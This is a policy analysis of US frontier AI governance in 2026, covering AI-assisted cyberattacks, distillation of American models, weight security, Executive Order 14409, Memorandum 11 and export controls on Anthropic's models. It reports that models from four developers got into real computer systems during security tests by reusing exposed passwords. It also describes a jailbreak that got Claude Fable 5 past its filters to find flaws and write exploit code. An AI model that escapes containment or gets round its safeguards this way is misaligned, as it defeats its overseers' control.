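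On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness.

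This complicates the case for restricting the best models. Glasswing could not have stopped attacks that used open models, and the victims had mostly failed to fix familiar problems. Restrictions on Mythos may still have prevented worse attacks, which would not appear in the statistics. But the British evidence suggests that most organizations gain more protection from installing updates and controlling passwords than from any decision about who may use a frontier model.

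### Copying through ordinary accounts

Limiting access to a model also makes it harder to copy. The developers' complaints in early 2026 concerned models that almost any customer could use.

In February, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was still distilling American models and disguising its access to them. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer in China. Its blog post gave these details:

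| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Each account made fewer than 700 exchanges on average. A busy programmer could easily make as many, which helps explain why such traffic is hard to spot. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from other firms, but it did not publish the records. It also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

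DeepSeek has denied an earlier version of the charge. When *Nature* published a paper on its R1 model in September 2025, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data might include text those models had produced.

How much a copier gains depends on the skill being copied and on the model it starts with. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its factual accuracy. Reasoning seems to transfer much better. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics exam after training on examples produced with R1. The same starting model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. The training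 on R1's examples used about 800,000 of them, so even the smallest total in Anthropic's table could be useful if the company behind it chose its questions well.

Some independent researchers still thought American developers were overstating the effect of distillation. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, doubted that 150,000 exchanges could have made much difference to DeepSeek's models overall. The Chinese companies also have strong engineers and publish original research. Distillation probably saved them time and money on particular skills, but it's a poor explanation for their whole position.

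The federal government sided with the developers. The House select committee had already concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek very likely used unlawful distillation. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns and promised to share information about them with American companies. This should help, because a reseller blocked by one developer can move its customers to another developer's models.

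These protections may help for only a short time. In 2025, the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute later found narrower gaps, but warned that open models might not repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These measurements do not show how much of the catching up came from distillation.

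### Theft of weights and the weakness of voluntary security

A thief who gets a model's weights does not need to train a copy. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet keep out the most capable states. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven sets of American security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health care, to learn how the government could get AI companies to improve their security.

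They found that such rules work when four things are in place: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that fall short. Where one is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps remain. The study then compared four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who would run it | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for developers of high-risk models | A new Commerce Department institute, created by Congress | High | High |
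| Security approval as a condition of federal sales | GSA, through an extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | A consortium | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No single body | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues advised basing the choice of approach on how dangerous officials think AI could become and whether market pressure is enough. If officials expect catastrophic harm, strict government rules may be justified. For a more modest risk, industry programs or voluntary cooperation may do.

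On that reasoning, the events of spring 2026 strengthened the case for mandatory standards, at least for models like Mythos. The theft of such a model would hurt many people besides its developer, so the developer's own losses give it too little reason to pay for the best security. Federal purchasing puts only limited pressure on developers to improve security. It doesn't affect those that don't want government customers, and agencies that had paid $1 for a year of Claude or ChatGPT were offering little money in return for expensive defenses. A drawback of strict rules is that only a few large companies might be able to afford to comply.

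The known security failures mostly involved fairly ordinary mistakes. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. In April, unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). None of the three involved stolen weights, but the last is embarrassing for a program that depends on controlling access carefully.

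Companies also had trouble keeping their own models contained. In September, Martin reported that models from four American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had got into real computer systems that summer during security tests. Most used simple methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A company that makes such mistakes around its test systems probably has some of the same weaknesses in the systems that hold its model weights.

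### Agencies seek a banned company's model

The abilities that made Mythos Preview dangerous also attracted the people who protect government networks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using it. The story relied on two anonymous sources, one of whom said the model was also being used more widely within the Pentagon. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) said the news agency could not immediately verify the report.

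Axios did not know what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. If the report is right, one of the Pentagon's own agencies was using Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon was telling judges that the company's products endangered its systems. This may not have breached the formal exclusion, which concerns contracts, if the NSA got free access through Glasswing. But the NSA's use is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future model, since Mythos Preview was a new model released after the dispute began.

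A better reason for the government may have been that an agency can test a model on an isolated copy of its own software and check each reported flaw, which requires much less trust than using the model to plan an operation. But that also supports limiting particular uses rather than treating everything a supplier makes as a threat.

Civilian officials were also interested in Mythos. On April 17, Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss the government's use of the model. Both sides called the meeting productive, and Axios' sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon. By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted when it ruled for the company.

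In the meantime, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. CISA helps defend civilian agencies and infrastructure such as power and water systems, so it had at least as much use for a list of unpatched flaws as they did. OpenAI took advantage of the confusion by offering a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign governments.

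Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, argued that Washington had concentrated on securing AI systems and done little to protect older software from attackers who use AI. They wanted Congress to spend $500 million on matching credits for using frontier models to find and fix flaws. The proposal would help organizations that Glasswing left out, particularly local governments. But small utilities often lack the staff to install the patches they already have, so finding more flaws would be of little use to them without help with repairs.

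### CAISI's testing agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for dangers to national security. Its predecessor had reached similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated those to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Anthropic was therefore working with CAISI while suing another part of the government.

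The agreements cover testing before a model's public release, further assessment afterward, and joint research on frontier models' abilities and security. Government staff can do some of the work in classified settings, which lets them compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyber operations. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to answer, testers cannot tell whether it has a dangerous ability, so they need a version that will answer. They also need to test the protected version, because most people will use that one.

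CAISI's testing remains voluntary, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The center cannot force a developer to sign an agreement or to delay a release because of a bad result. Companies still have reasons to cooperate, since they get expert testing that they could not easily do themselves, and a warning before release does them much less harm than a disaster afterward. But a company in a close race with its competitors has a strong reason to give the testers as little time as possible, and in May federal law set no minimum.

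## June 2026: an order on testing and a memorandum on national security use

In June 2026, President Trump signed two documents on frontier AI. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, set up voluntary government testing of models with advanced hacking abilities and directed agencies to strengthen their networks. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaced Biden's Memorandum 25. The order mostly covers what developers do before they release a model, while the memorandum mostly covers how the government buys and uses models afterward.

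### Defending networks, sometimes with the same models

Much of the order concerns the government's own computers. It gave the Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for those systems across agencies, 30 days to "prioritize" cyber defense, leaving them to decide what to do. CISA had the firmer task of issuing binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow, and helping states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

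The order therefore treats some models as dangerous enough for a classified assessment and also calls for officials to help small organizations get them. These aims are compatible because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. But each new customer adds an account that someone can steal or misuse. Unauthorized users had already reached Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor in April, and a rural hospital is unlikely to guard its access any better than the contractor did.

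Trump also told the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. When several companies scan the same program with AI, its maintainers may receive many reports of the same flaw, mixed with false alarms. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first.

The choice of Treasury puzzled people in the industry, because CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) normally lead such work. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) suggested that it might reflect Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large part in AI policy since Mythos. Funding was another problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relies on existing appropriations, and Treasury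 had not specifically asked for clearinghouse funding in its 2027 budget. The Service also warned that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be especially useful to them.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and creates no new offense.

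### Who decides that a model is covered

Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

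This test measures what a model can do, so it avoids the main weakness of Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. However, a developer can no longer work out in advance whether a model qualifies and has to ask. The test also covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

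The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and Pentagon contracts and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

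Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense. If it were public, attackers would learn which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But assessors with security clearances could also keep it secret, so secrecy is a weak reason to reject the proposal. A better reason is that an extra reviewer would use up part of a short testing period.

### The 30 days, with an example

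Under the framework, a developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are outside organizations that get a model early to find and fix flaws, much as the members of Project Glasswing did. Public release may come weeks or months after these partners get the model.

The government is supposed to see the model before the partners do. Many accounts gave the deadline as public release, which is loosely true but leaves out when the partners get access. A story in Fortune (2026) described vetting for up to a month before public release, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, wrote of review "prior to public release".

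Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to partners on September 1 and to sell it to the public on November 1.

| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2 | The developer asks whether the model is covered | The developer decides whether to ask; the NSA's director decides the answer |
| August 2 | Earliest start of government access | The developer, which can also offer less than 30 days or nothing |
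| August | Choice of trusted partners | The developer and the government together |
| September 1 | Partners receive the model | The developer |
| November 1 | Public release | The developer |

If the 30 days were counted back from public release, government access would not start until October 2, a month after the partners received the model. Under the actual text, the government could get access 91 days before public release, although the order does not specify whether its testers keep that access after September 1.

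If the NSA found on August 20 that the model can hack into power plants, it could warn the developer and ask for a delay, but the order gives it no power to impose one. The order also has no procedure for resolving disputes over partners, such as when officials object to a foreign bank the developer wants to include.

The order imposes no penalty if the developer declines to take part. The developer can give the model to partners on September 1 as planned, or skip that stage and release it to everyone. It would lose whatever help the government offers and perhaps some goodwill. The Congressional Research Service listed refusals by major developers among the possible gaps, along with criteria that cover too few models and reviews that are too short to find the risks.

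Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, such as the export controls the government used later in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A developer could therefore refuse to join the framework and still face a government order under another law.

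### From 90 days to 30

The White House had nearly issued the order in May. On May 20 it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, while some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken with him, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

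Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work like licensing and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory (Fortune (2026), citing Politico).

The draft already contained the disclaimer about licensing. The main change was to the access period, as Lennett (2026) showed in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* by quoting both versions. The draft allowed access up to 90 days before release to trusted partners, and the signed order allows it up to 30 days before. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The only other notable difference it found was that NIST would now be consulted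 through the Secretary of Commerce.

The shorter period would leave testers with fewer models to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch in which developers released six models. At that rate, testers would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. A month is also enough time to run existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours on the UK institute's hardest cyber range. But it is too short to develop a test for an unexpected ability, given that the institute needed five months to build that range.

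Companies had also worried that a long period might stop them from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests. The signed order shortens the possible wait but does not settle whether an ally's testers are "trusted partners" who must get access after the US government.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". That seems right, since the signed document still gave the government a role in releases, though a shorter one, despite objections from people who wanted it to have none.

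The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a balance between innovation and security, and contrasted it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Senator Bernie Sanders criticized the order as voluntary and said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the order's voluntarism a "fiction" and feared that officials would use it to control other aspects of AI, including content. Sanders has the better case on the text alone, because a developer can ignore the framework. Thierer's objection depends on how officials use their other powers.

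The White House also insisted that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", which is hard to reconcile with its role in choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a model two months early can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool, while its competitor has to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein raised this problem with the draft but thought the security benefits outweighed it. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish selection criteria based on what an organization does. This would be an easy improvement, since officials could explain who qualifies without revealing anything about the benchmark.

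### What Memorandum 11 asks of agencies

Memorandum 11 arranges its policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives the full text.

Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and get the newest models to their staff without delay. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers. Adaptation means adjusting commercial or open-source models for particular missions. Agencies may build or customize their own technology when security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

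Assurance covers testing and control. AI systems must be reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable", and the memorandum defines each term. For example, a system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, including the protection of civil liberties.

The emphasis on several suppliers responds to a real weakness, the military's reliance on Claude alone for classified work. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blamed Biden's memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". That is mostly unfair, because Memorandum 25 had tried to make it easier for new companies to compete, and the Pentagon still depended on Claude 13 months into Trump's second term.

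The memorandum also offers developers more help with security than any earlier document. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with companies to protect the most advanced models, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The agencies can share intelligence on threats, help vet employees, run joint attack exercises and strengthen the physical and cyber security of data centers. RAND had concluded in 2024 that companies would probably need this kind of help to withstand attacks by the most capable states. But the partnerships are voluntary for companies, and the memorandum sets no minimum standard for those that stay out.

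A separate task was to plan high-security computing centers and a test range where agencies could try AI on national security work, if Congress provided the money. The Director of National Intelligence was also to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI.

### The bar on suppliers disabling a system

The memorandum's most contested provision covers systems that the government is already using. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

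The dispute with Anthropic is the obvious background to this requirement, but Anthropic seems to have met it already, since the company could not alter or shut off a deployed model. The requirement looks harder for OpenAI to meet because it operates its own safety filters. If agencies apply the text literally, OpenAI, the Pentagon's preferred supplier, would have to give up some control or get approval for significant changes.

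Requiring approval for changes could also delay security fixes. If attackers find a way to trick a model into leaking files, the supplier may need to change a filter within hours. A contract could address this by approving urgent repairs in advance, but a blanket ban on unapproved changes would leave systems exposed for longer.

A related provision directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency can keep using such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, but the head of the agency must report the exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

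The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this provision as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Klare reads it similarly. The text is less clear, because it never mentions usage policies or requires "any lawful use". A supplier that states a limit openly and keeps to its contract could therefore argue that it has done nothing inconsistent with the memorandum. An official could answer that a usage limit is one of the "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" that agencies must eliminate.

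That vagueness probably gives agencies more bargaining power than a precise rule would, because suppliers cannot be sure which refusals will count against them. The exception process limits the damage when an agency badly needs the product. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The memorandum addresses only part of that concern, by making it easier to buy from the company's competitors.

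### What happened to the Biden rules

Trump rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", including the 2024 framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required safeguards for others. Few of the framework's specific prohibitions have an equivalent in the new text.

| Biden framework's prohibition | Memorandum 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlawfully" suppressing free speech | No use of AI to "censor free speech" | Kept, in broader words |
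| Profiling or tracking people solely because they exercised legal rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance"; use must respect civil liberties | Weakened |
| Estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight | General duty to test AI systems | Weakened |
| Inferring religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometrics alone | No specific rule | Dropped |
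| Making the final decision on immigration status or entry | No specific rule | Dropped |
| Issuing intelligence reports based only on AI without a sufficient warning | No specific rule | Dropped |
| Removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons | Commanders remain accountable; nuclear weapons not mentioned | Dropped |

Memorandum 11 adds a ban on embedding "ideological bias", which resembles the 2025 order on "woke AI".

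Dropping a prohibition does not make the conduct legal, because the Constitution, privacy statutes and agencies' own policies still apply. Some of the old bans also repeated existing law. The bigger loss is of bans on conduct that the law may allow but Biden's officials thought unwise. For example, an analyst who passes on an AI-written report without a warning, or an official who lets a model decide an immigration case, may not be breaking any statute.

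Most of the other provisions changed too:

| Subject | Biden memorandum and framework | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact uses | Testing, risk assessment, training and monitoring before and during use | A new policy within 90 days, consistent with OMB's civilian rules "to the extent appropriate" |
| Exceptions | An agency could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver | An agency can keep a supplier it should otherwise drop, for up to a year |
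| Public reporting | Yearly count of waivers | None required |
| Testing of frontier models | Commerce's AI Safety Institute led voluntary testing; NSA and Energy ran classified tests | The Pentagon, NSA and Director of National Intelligence write standard methods; Commerce has no assigned role |
| Protecting developers | Identify threats and adjust intelligence priorities | Direct help for willing companies |
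| Skilled people | Bring foreign experts into the American AI industry | Special hiring and pay, and a reserve of outside experts; nothing on immigration |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to the Pentagon's existing directive | Update the directive within 90 days, then review it every year |

The new policy on high-impact uses could restore most of the framework's safeguards that Trump removed if it closely follows OMB's M-25-21, which requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight. It would be less likely to restore the outright bans, because M-25-21 relies on safeguards for sensitive uses. The phrase "to the extent appropriate" also gives the drafters considerable discretion to require less.

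### Civil liberties and trust

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued that Trump had replaced detailed protections with general promises. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to respect civil liberties. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons.

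Both criticisms are sound. A memorandum cannot take away a permanent resident's constitutional or statutory rights, and the same passage also requires respect for constitutional protections in general. But an official who writes a checklist from this text might check only for harm to citizens.

In its fact sheet, the White House called civil liberties "non-negotiable" and said the old memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates", but it did not name a project that the old rules had delayed. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little by itself, because the law already prohibited such surveillance. The ban does not cover the government's legal purchases of Americans' data, which had worried Dario Amodei.

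Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, defended the memorandum's general approach in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. He argued that the government depends on technology it did not build and cannot easily replace, so it has to use contracts, testing and competition among suppliers to make that technology trustworthy. But he thought the memorandum had not settled whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. He wanted Congress to write the surveillance ban and the testing requirements into law.

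Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in the memorandum, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift toward speed. They probably disagree because they focus on different parts of it. Biden also wanted faster adoption, more suppliers and human accountability, so the goals changed little. But his officials had also written down which uses were forbidden and what an agency had to do before each sensitive use, and those enforceable details changed a lot.

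Horowitz mainly doubted the people who would apply the policy. He approved of making commanders accountable, but argued that this works only if officials respect checks on their power, and that the White House had spent 18 months acting as if there were none. A supporter of Trump would reject this criticism, which is of the administration rather than the text, but it matters because a policy with few specific rules depends more on the judgment of whoever carries it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum's plans for updated military policies and more technical staff.

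### The autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs how the military develops and uses autonomous weapons. It became more important after the dispute with Anthropic, because the limit OpenAI's contract sets on these weapons depends partly on department policy.

Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a June 12 letter that a rapid update to the directive could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force.

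An update need not do any of those things. Horowitz noted that officials already expected one and thought it made sense given how fast the technology was changing. An article in Just Security, a national security law journal, argued for tighter definitions instead of an overhaul, because people use "autonomous weapon" for everything from a missile defense system under human supervision to a machine that picks its own targets. Clearer terms would also help suppliers, since any vagueness in the directive carries over into contracts that rely on it.

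Still, Gallego had reason to ask, because Hegseth had already listed testing among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and 90 days is a short time to revise rules on when a machine may kill.

### Which deadlines agencies met

The public record is best for three of the order's tasks and one of Memorandum 11's:

| Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Binding directive to protect civilian agencies | July 2 | CISA issued one on June 10 |
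| Vulnerability clearinghouse | July 2 | The White House announced its launch on July 14 |
| Voluntary framework for testing models | August 1 | Finished by the deadline but not published |
| Updated directive on autonomous weapons | September 3 | No revised version appears to be public |

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised on June 4 to issue a directive implementing the order by the end of that week, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). The directive that CISA (2026) released six days later tells agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and lets them postpone work on less serious ones. That is a sensible response to the large number of vulnerabilities discovered by AI, but CISA was also assigned to get AI tools to hospitals and utilities, and it is less clear what it had done about that by July 2.

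The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, was announced on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It may have started work earlier, since officials said in the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. They did not say how many it had received or repaired, so its value is hard to judge.

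Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the testing framework met its deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents.

It is unclear how many of Memorandum 11's other tasks agencies finished on time. The policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due on September 3, and the new purchasing processes and security partnerships on October 3. The policy matters most because Trump rescinded Biden's rules immediately without setting detailed interim ones. Until agencies have the new policy, the safeguards on AI in those systems are the memorandum's general requirements, existing law, agencies' own policies and any terms suppliers have negotiated into their contracts.

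## June to December 2026: restricted releases and an unpublished testing framework

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before letting foreigners use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days, and before they ended, OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the government's request. In August the administration finished the voluntary testing framework that the order had called for, but refused to publish it.

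### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block help with hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total looking for ways around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that officials had also approved the release.

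Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), published in News Times. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

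The rule applied only to foreigners, but it covered those living in the United States, such as a Canadian programmer in Seattle on a work visa. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in an evening, so it blocked everyone.

### A disputed jailbreak

Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, but he did not explain what was wrong with them. The background was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

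According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws in the company's tests, and that every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit code.

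If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not deprive attackers of any capability, because they could have used Kimi instead. The comparison comes from Anthropic, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Officials could still reasonably worry that the bypass would unlock more of the model's capabilities. Fable was Mythos with filters, so a jailbreak that defeated all the filters would have given the public something close to Mythos. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it judged that the Amazon technique had only unblocked requests within that margin. Officials who doubted this had good reason to investigate urgently and perhaps to ask for a short pause, but less reason to cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the filters.

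Some people suspected that the motive was spite, because the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later makes spite a less convincing explanation for the whole policy, though spite may have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic.

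### What Anthropic agreed to

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, but only to American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

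Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times quoted his warning that Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter". Spencer Fane pointed out that he gave no criteria for bringing back the license and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

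Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company said researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is awkward for Commerce, which had pulled the product when only the old safeguards were in place.

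Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of testing with federal agencies. Under Executive Order 14409, developers could decline to provide early access, but Anthropic had now publicly committed to it, and the department it was dealing with had kept the option of reimposing the license.

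### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

Also on June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that officials had requested the limit. The company did not want such limits to become the long-term default, because they kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

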